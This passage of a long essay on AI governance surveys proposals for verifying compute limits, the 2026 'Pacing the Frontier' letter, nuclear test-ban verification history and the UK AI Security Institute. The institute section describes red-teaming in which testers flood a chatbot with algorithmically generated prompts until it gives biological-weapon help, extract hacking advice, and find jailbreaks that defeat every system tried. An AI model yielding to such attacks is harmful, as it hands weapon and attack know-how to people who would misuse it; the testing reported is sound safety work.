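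Two companies were testing such equipment by the second half of 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms are describing their own work, and they are using only a few racks, while a data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips. *Fides*, an open-source project that builds on the same approach, reports that Amodo graded 17 pieces of necessary engineering and found only four active. That report is second-hand and its categories add up to 18 rather than 17, but it suggests that most of the work has barely begun.

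### How long the rest would take

Scher and Thiergart look at three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a test result belongs to the right model. For the second goal they describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run.

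To rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the records of a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to account for roughly 92 per cent or more of its chip-hours. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the centre has 876 million in a year. A centre with 5,000 such chips has only 44 million and could not finish the run in that time, although it might contribute to a run shared with other centres.

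They also propose a way to prevent large training runs rather than detect them. Engineers could connect chips at high speed within small groups but limit the connections between groups. Training one large model across groups requires much more traffic between them than answering users' questions does. To check the limit, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), found that some kinds of agreement between states would be much easier to verify than others. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify, largely because no military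 wants inspectors examining its weapons. Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions throughout, for example that checks would have to cover small data centres and highly secret uses, so a narrower agreement might be verifiable sooner.

In their design, both sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. Each state's own chips or network equipment produce hashes of its work. The state later brings the original data to the neutral centre, where a program checks that it matches the hashes and tests it against the rules. The other state can also keep its tests secret, so developers can't prepare a model for the exact questions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) supports one part of this plan. It concludes that existing technology is good enough to build data centres that protect AI models from the most capable states, although it is about theft rather than treaties.

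*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper published in the same month as the Oxford report, described six largely independent layers of checks. One uses features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, namely network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. An inspector needs to know both that the declared work followed the rules and that nobody did undeclared work elsewhere, and each layer could provide some evidence on both points. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes ready to implement, since these need no new technology, but could not say how well the programmes would work. It would probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

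| Report | Available soon | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI, November 2024) | Physical inspections immediately; a chip registry in under a year | Location checks by signal timing, 2–4 years; secure add-on processors that check a chip's work, 2–5 years |
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford, July 2025) | Monitoring devices separate from the chip, perhaps several months | New features on chips, several years; verifiable rules for data centres, within five years |
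| Baker and colleagues (RAND, July 2025) | Whistleblower programmes | Chip features, network taps and sensors, after substantial research |
| Harack (Oxford, April 2026) | Confidential computing for commercial models | A robust system, a few years |

These estimates are less certain than they appear. Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of theirs, and assumed political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Oxford estimate of several months also assumes a focused effort. About a year after it appeared, Amodo was still working on a single-rack pilot, which suggests there had been no such effort.

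MIRI has continued to work on both the politics and the engineering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a complete system of network taps and repeated computation for existing data centres. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks engineers, security specialists and people with experience of international policy to point out its errors, a sign that the basic design is still unsettled.

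A working verification system would also be only as useful as the rule it enforced. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could confirm that a model stayed below a compute limit or a test score without anyone knowing whether that made it safe. An agreement would therefore have the same weaknesses as today's thresholds and evaluations.

### What people in the industry asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

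The signatories of the open letter worried that AI systems that automate AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Their request, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was for the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed", not for an immediate slowdown.

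The letter left open what these tools should be, but some of the responses were more specific. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed domestic regulation, which avoids the hardest part of the problem, getting access to companies in another country, because a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors.

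Amodei made more detailed requests in two essays. In one, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like that of employees, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

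In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

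Embedded evaluators need no new hardware, so a law could require them soon. They resemble the personnel-based layers in the RAND paper, which are the closest to being ready. But they work best in a company that has to cooperate with its own government. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an American evaluator the same access as an employee, and Anthropic is unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator that access. A slowdown that included both countries would still need the tools that Shavit and the later reports describe.

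### Whether the tools came too late

The idea of verification is older than any of these designs. Amodo dates the field to a paper that researchers from industry, universities and think tanks published a month before GPT-3 came out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) fits that description, so both governance and technical researchers were involved from the start. However, the first detailed scheme for checking large training runs was Shavit's in 2023, and pilots of the network equipment began only in 2026.

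Governments need verification tools at different times for different kinds of limit. European regulators have had a use for checks on unreported training runs since the AI Act's duties for large models took effect in 2025. Checks between states are not yet needed. Amodei mentions that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is far short of an agreement to limit training. The clearest demand came from the signatories of the letter "Pacing the Frontier", who asked in July 2026 for tools that were not ready. By the Oxford estimate, a serious five-year effort beginning then would finish in 2031, whereas the same effort beginning in 2020 would have finished a year before the letter.

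The charge is stronger here than for evaluations or compute because researchers could have started most of this work sooner. A capability test needs a model with capabilities worth testing, but hashes, network taps and random inspections existed long before large language models. Delay also does more harm in hardware than in software, because a new chip feature protects only later chips, which take years to replace older ones. Mauricio observed in a 2022 post, which AI Safety Fundamentals also published, that politically acceptable ways of catching violators did not exist and that engineers would have to make them. Yet by the following April, five or fewer people were doing technical work on hardware with large-scale risks in mind.

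The separation plausibly contributed too. The governance researchers whose documents Wei Dai read in 2019 assumed that safety would be affordable, so they had little reason to work out how to verify a halt. Many technical researchers did have a reason, but they worked on alignment instead. MIRI is the best example. Its 2014 agenda was purely technical, and its estimates of how long it would take to track the world's chips came ten years later. If the two groups had compared their assumptions earlier, some of the work on verification might well have begun around 2020.

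However, closer contact between technical safety and governance researchers would not have supplied all the missing skills. Most alignment researchers were not chip designers or security engineers, and those professions belonged to neither community. Some people who understood the case for a halt also thought a halt was too unlikely to plan for.

Another reply is that nobody would have paid for the tools or installed them without political demand. This is convincing for installation, because new chip features might need the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and states would have to admit foreign equipment to their data centres. Harack and colleagues write that computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will. Confidential computing reached the market because of demand from customers, not a treaty. But designs and prototypes need far less money and nobody's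 permission, so the absence of political demand does not excuse the lack of them. If a small team can build a demonstration device in a few months, a philanthropic foundation could have paid for one in 2021. The separation therefore probably delayed design and testing by two or three years, but it does not explain why the equipment is missing from data centres.

Those years probably would not have changed any decision, though two are candidates. The first is the American export controls of October 2022, which barred the sale of advanced chips to China, partly for fear that the chips would help it develop weapons. Shavit and the RAND authors both suggest that a way to verify how buyers use chips could allow narrower restrictions. But China would have had to accept inspections, and American officials who wanted to hold back its whole AI industry would have kept the ban anyway. The second is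 Congress's retreat from stricter AI rules, which Baker and colleagues link to lobbyists' warnings that regulation would make America lose its lead to China. A tested way to check Chinese compliance would have weakened that argument, but only if there was an agreement with China to check, and in 2024 neither government was negotiating one.

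## Nuclear test-ban verification as a precedent

Critics of the separation often point to nuclear arms control, where they believe technical and diplomatic work went together. *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, an essay written after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, argues that think tanks and campaign groups tell policymakers what AI researchers have found, but nobody tells researchers which tools a law would need. The essay attributes weak legislation to this lack of "direct feedback loops" rather than to ignorance of the risks. It quotes a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, on the scientists who advised governments during the Cold War and sometimes acted as back-channel diplomats.

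Supporters of this view propose an organisation that would keep the exchange going. Its staff would ask policymakers what they would regulate if the technology allowed it, give the question to a technical team, and come back with a method and a draft proposal that uses it.

The historical case relies on two treaties. Negotiators of a nuclear test ban had no reliable way to detect underground explosions, so the American government paid for Vela Uniform, a seismology research programme whose results helped make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 possible. Before diplomats asked for them, engineers also prepared inspection methods for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Both accounts are broadly right, but they leave out how long the treaties took and what else delayed them.

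### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Radioactive debris and sound waves reveal an explosion in the air or the sea. A deep underground explosion may produce no evidence at a distance except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

In 1958 seismologists relied on the direction in which the ground first moved to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the first wave lifts the ground at some stations and lowers it at others. This test worked badly for small events, because a weak wave rises gradually out of the background noise and nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

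A better test compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the main scholarly history of these methods, explains that explosions produce weak surface waves. A nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands, for example, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have measured about 6.1. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller (10²·² ≈ 160). The typical difference is nearer sixfold, which is still enough to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists discovered this in the early 1960s, too late to affect the first negotiations.

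### Why the smallest detectable test mattered

Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so a ban that covered smaller tests would leave more seismic events unexplained. The United States wanted the right to inspect these events on Soviet territory. Each inspection team would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The Soviet government saw such visits as an opportunity for espionage.

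Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to assess what a monitoring network could do. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, of 1.7 kilotons. They recommended about 170 land-based posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Two American physicists calculated that achieving the same rate down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations.

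American tests that October suggested that the recommended network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. The scientists met again in late 1959 and argued about how to convert a test's yield in kilotons, Y, into a seismic magnitude, M. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

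| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The formulas give nearly the same results for large tests but not for small ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. Much of the disagreement was about whether to include readings from a range of distances at which seismic waves are naturally weak, which the Americans kept and the Soviets left out.

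Every scientist at the meeting took their own country's side, including Hans Bethe, an American physicist who supported a test ban. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that American officials had told the American scientists to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough to support both sides' readings.

### How closely scientists and diplomats worked together

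The American government at first kept the technical work separate from the diplomacy. Before the 1958 conference, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the experts would treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter" and would probably need no political guidance. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

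Earlier that year, Bethe had led a panel that judged the political advantages of a ban, although it included no diplomats or political scientists. Richards and Zavales consider this a lasting problem in test-ban debates. Scientists can estimate how many secret tests a monitoring network would miss, but whether that number is acceptable is a political question.

Vela Uniform came closer to what the critics have in mind. In March 1959 a government panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended a large increase in seismological research. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* noted that existing estimates depended on a small sample of nuclear tests. That year the Defense Department started Project Vela, which included Vela Uniform. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and according to Barth it then grew more than thirtyfold.

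Some of the money paid for standard instruments at 120 stations around the world, although Eastern Bloc countries declined to take part, as *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020) recounts. Within three years, seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and had found that placing instruments in deep boreholes made them five to ten times more sensitive.

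The new research also exposed a flaw in a proposed compromise. In 1960 the United States suggested banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit while asking for a moratorium on smaller tests. But seismic waves depend on the local rock, and later measurements showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. The same limit would therefore have let the United States test weapons four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. Negotiators would have needed seismologists to tell them this, but seismologists did not yet know it in 1960.

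Vela Uniform is good evidence that a government can get a tool by defining the problem and paying people to solve it. However, the United States spent the money to learn about foreign weapons as well as for the test ban, and Richards and Zavales found that the greatest improvements came after 1963, when seismologists were monitoring real underground tests.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1996

By early 1963, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Even if they had agreed on a number, a comprehensive ban probably lacked enough support in the Senate.

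They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions, because both governments assumed they could monitor these tests from outside each other's territory. Underground testing continued at about one explosion a week for the next 30 years.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the network that the Geneva experts had recommended. Governments still took almost three more decades to conclude the comprehensive treaty. They discussed it briefly in the late 1970s but did not begin formal multilateral negotiations until 1994. Console's *The GSE Story* traces the design of the treaty's verification system through meetings of scientific experts that began in 1958, decades before those negotiations.

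The treaty then faced the same difficulty. The State Department (2013) called the technology for monitoring explosions around the world "mature", but the United States had still not ratified the treaty.

### Missile inspections prepared in advance

The INF Treaty gives the critics a stronger example. It allowed each country to station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes as unprecedented. Henrietta Toivanen's report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, found that engineers had developed the verification methods before anyone raised the subject in the negotiations. The work made a difference "only after a period of latency", when political conditions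 had changed.

But some of the equipment was still unfinished. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, American inspectors had to distinguish permitted SS-25 missiles from banned SS-20s, and they planned to use CargoScan, a machine that could take images through the walls of a railway car. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the monitoring equipment was still in research, development and acquisition in January 1988, a month after the two leaders signed the treaty.

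CargoScan fell behind schedule, and Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015). The two countries still carried out more than 150 initial inspections in July and August 1988, and American inspectors began work at Votkinsk. Two governments that wanted an agreement were therefore willing to sign it when the verification method was sound but the equipment was unfinished.

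### When technical advice made agreement harder

Experts sometimes gave opponents of a test ban arguments that turned out to be wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that seismologists could not distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales found that key advisers had generally understated what monitoring could achieve.

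Physicists at RAND also calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. An explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could then have escaped detection. The theory was sound, but building such a cavity was very hard. An American project to test the idea planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

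A commenter on Mauricio's 2022 post, which AI Safety Fundamentals also published, relays Richard Burns's account of a similar problem. In Burns's account, engineers working on the comprehensive treaty's monitoring system pursued technical perfection beyond what the governments needed, which delayed the negotiations and let opponents portray the system as inadequate. A brief summary in a forum comment is weak evidence, but the history of the earlier talks makes the account plausible. Negotiators need someone to decide when the remaining risk is small enough, because engineers can always find another way to cheat.

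The same commenter cites Coe and Vaynman (2020) to support the view that arms control agreements have often depended on new ways to monitor a rival from a distance, or at close range with little intrusion. The 1963 treaty fits this pattern because it covered the tests that governments could detect from outside and left out those for which the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil.

Better monitoring does not remove other objections, though. In a study of space arms control, the Aerospace Corporation (2024) found that people had often blamed verification for stalled talks when political and strategic disagreements were the larger cause. The test ban's history after the late 1960s suggests the same.

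### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons scientists mostly worked for governments, which could direct their research and see their results. Most leading AI researchers work for companies, so a government has to hire them, pay for their advice or compel their employers to cooperate. The AI Safety Atlas makes this point too.

The difference matters less for some tools than for others. Seismologists had not been government weapons designers either. In 1958 they worked at a few tens of institutions worldwide, and an observatory at Columbia University produced much of the early research on surface waves. The American government enlisted them with grants, and a government today could do the same for work on network taps or tamper-resistant chips. Testing a frontier model before its release is harder to arrange because the company that owns the model controls access to it.

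The seismologists' role also weakens the analogy with technical AI safety and governance research. Vela Uniform succeeded by bringing in a third profession, not by getting bomb designers and diplomats to work more closely together. Verifying AI agreements likewise depends on people outside both fields, such as chip designers.

A more serious difference is that a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run produces no comparable signal. A state that wants to know what a rival's data centre is computing needs equipment or inspectors inside it, or a skilled spy. The Soviet Union accepted a partial ban in 1963 partly because it did not have to admit inspectors, and limits on AI training offer no equally easy first step.

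AI also changes faster than the geology that seismologists study. They could still use a 1962 earthquake record in 1996, but a method for checking training runs may need revision when developers change how they train models.

Within about ten years of the 1958 conference, joint technical and diplomatic work had given the United States a tool it needed for a comprehensive ban. The treaty took 38 years, so the lack of that tool explains at most the first decade of the delay. The INF case is still a good reason to build AI verification tools before governments ask for them, since political conditions can change faster than engineers can work. But the test-ban precedent is weak evidence that closer cooperation between technical safety and governance researchers would by itself have produced an agreement.

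## The UK AI Security Institute

The American government paid seismologists to improve test-ban monitoring while most of them stayed at their own institutions. In 2023 the British government instead began hiring AI researchers as its own staff. If separating technical safety from governance research had left too few people able to advise a government, Britain should have struggled to fill these jobs.

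The hiring began with the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year. He recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

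### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them, according to its *First progress report* (2023). *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) and *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) also give the number of researchers. The latest official figure is in DSIT's annual report (2026).

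| Date | Years of frontier AI experience | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | More than 50 | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | More than 30 |
| 2025–26 | Not given | More than 100 |

Total years of experience can make a team look bigger than it is, because one veteran adds as much as several recent graduates. The number of researchers is more informative, and it grew more slowly than the early totals suggest. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. Three months later the institute had just over 30, though it had still built a working team within a year.

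The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion and can award over £15 million in research grants. Its American counterpart has far less money.

### Pay, mission and temporary contracts

According to Hogarth's second report, the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it said, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. By 2026, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, a high salary for a civil servant. But The New York Times found that many had given up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some called their time in government a "tour of duty".

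The institute also had to work around normal civil service hiring. In 2024 it asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help attracting some of the most sought-after people in their fields, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). As one result, the institute's Head of Testing joined on a 24-month temporary appointment, under an exception to the usual rules (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Such appointments make specialists easier to hire, but the institute has to replace or reappoint them every two years.

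Outside partners supplied skills that the taskforce did not yet have. ARC Evals helped it assess risks before the Bletchley summit, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of social effects. OpenMined, a non-profit that later demonstrated confidential computing with the institute and Anthropic, joined in October 2023. The taskforce had 11 partners by then, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. An advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

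Many of the first recruits came from technical safety research at DeepMind, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. David Krueger, who had urged safety researchers to do more to support governance, helped plan the research and then returned to academia. Geoffrey Irving, who became a research director, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and was best known for "debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving, who joined about seven months later.

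Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, which suggests the division between governance and technical safety was not very rigid. Chris Summerfield, another research director, came from neither field. Summerfield is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, and joined the institute to lead research on how AI affects society.

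### What the testers found

At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. It looked at four subjects: misuse for chemical, biological or cyber attacks; effects on society; models acting autonomously; and the strength of safeguards. By 2026 it had tested more than 30 models.

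Much of the work on safeguards involves trying to break them. The New York Times watched four staff ask a chatbot in various ways for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers report such failures to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the testers what it has done.

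In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free to the public. Testers who use it don't have to write their own program for giving a model tasks and scoring the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Inspect may be the institute's most durable product, since it does not depend on any company's permission.

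The Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, brought together results from the institute's testing. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the limit would rise from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in two years. In biology and chemistry, AI systems outperformed researchers with PhDs on knowledge tests and helped non-experts do laboratory work they could not have done before.

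The institute's testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting around a model's safety rules. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that protections had improved but varied between companies, and that the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

AI models continued to improve on the institute's cyber tests in 2026. That spring the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. In July it warned that such measurements depend on how much computing power the testers can afford, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This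 helps explain why a testing body needs money for computing power as well as salaries. It also means that the doubling time is an estimate for a particular way of testing.

The institute also studies persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by the institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real, so the second result is more convincing than a change in survey answers would be.

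### The scientific report and the other institutes

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a survey of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and the institute provides the secretariat. The interim version appeared in May 2024 with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and a full version was due before the Paris summit of February 2025. Its organisers modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Like that panel's reports, it reviews existing research and points out where scientists disagree, so a government with no AI researchers of its own can at least find out what the evidence is.

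Britain helped other governments build similar teams. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with the United States for their institutes to work together on tests and standards, and a month later it announced a partnership with Canada that would let the British and Canadian institutes exchange staff. The institute wanted a network of such bodies to divide the work and make testing simpler for companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in 10 other countries, often set up with British help. Leung, for example, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year.

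These bodies share methods more easily than they share access to models. In April 2026, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

### Access by consent

Developers are not required to give the institute access to their models. This was already a problem in 2024, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to name developers who refused access, according to its statement on WiredGov. In its reply, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen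 the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promise did not clearly include a right to demand models.

A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the stated reason as making sure that American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Anthropic had given the institute exceptional access five months earlier.

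The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request after 17 days. That day the British government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government.

The episode shows the limits of what a British law could do. Parliament could perhaps overcome a company's reluctance by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not cancel an instruction from the US government to an American company. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China.

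The institute also cannot stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) calls its work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of a legal right to test models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to restrict or halt deployment. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Officials may then know that a model is dangerous but be unable to act.

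### The change of name

Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute, told a Commons committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. In his letter, Kyle (2025) mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This remit is narrower than the one Hogarth set out in 2024, which included the general effects of AI on people who use it. Quinn, a journalist, saw the change as mirroring the American government's move under President Trump away from a cautious approach.

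The institute's research has narrowed less than its new name suggests. It still lists human influence and society's resilience among its subjects, alongside alignment and AI control, and the persuasion study appeared 16 months after the renaming. But researchers on fairness and ethics had lost influence before that. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, became a research director in October 2023 but had given up the post by February 2024, partly to concentrate on other projects.

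### Criticism from Parliament

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told ministers that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister said the voluntary arrangements were in addition to binding laws on illegal content, according to the exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. This is a fair answer about the institute, because a testing body with no power over releases cannot prevent what a company chooses to allow, but it does not settle whether Britain should reconsider the voluntary approach.

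Another minister defended that approach in the House of Lords, arguing that developers give the institute early access because they respect it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The argument has some merit, since a company has less reason to cooperate with a body that could use the test results to block its product. The institute took a similar position in October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, writing that it was trying to help industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards, and not to impose requirements. But the events of September weaken the minister's argument, because respect for the institute did not ensure that developers kept providing models.

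MPs have also found the institute hard to reach. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date then offered fell when members were away. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It is sensible to keep a working method of defeating safeguards secret, but the secrecy and the difficulty of arranging a meeting together suggest that Parliament has benefited less than ministers from the expertise the government hired.

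### What the findings changed

The evidence of the institute's effect is strongest for safeguards. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan (2026) reported that the institute's testing had found many vulnerabilities in AI models. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". These accounts come from the government and its staff, and the companies' repairs have not made any model secure. But the accounts describe a direct effect that an adviser without technical skills could not have had.

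There is much less evidence that the institute has changed a model release. The permanent secretary's summary of the institute's year in DSIT's annual report covers models tested, access agreements, staff and software, but mentions no launch that a company delayed or cancelled. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Mythos, but Anthropic had announced six days earlier that it would not make the model public. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of its own tests.

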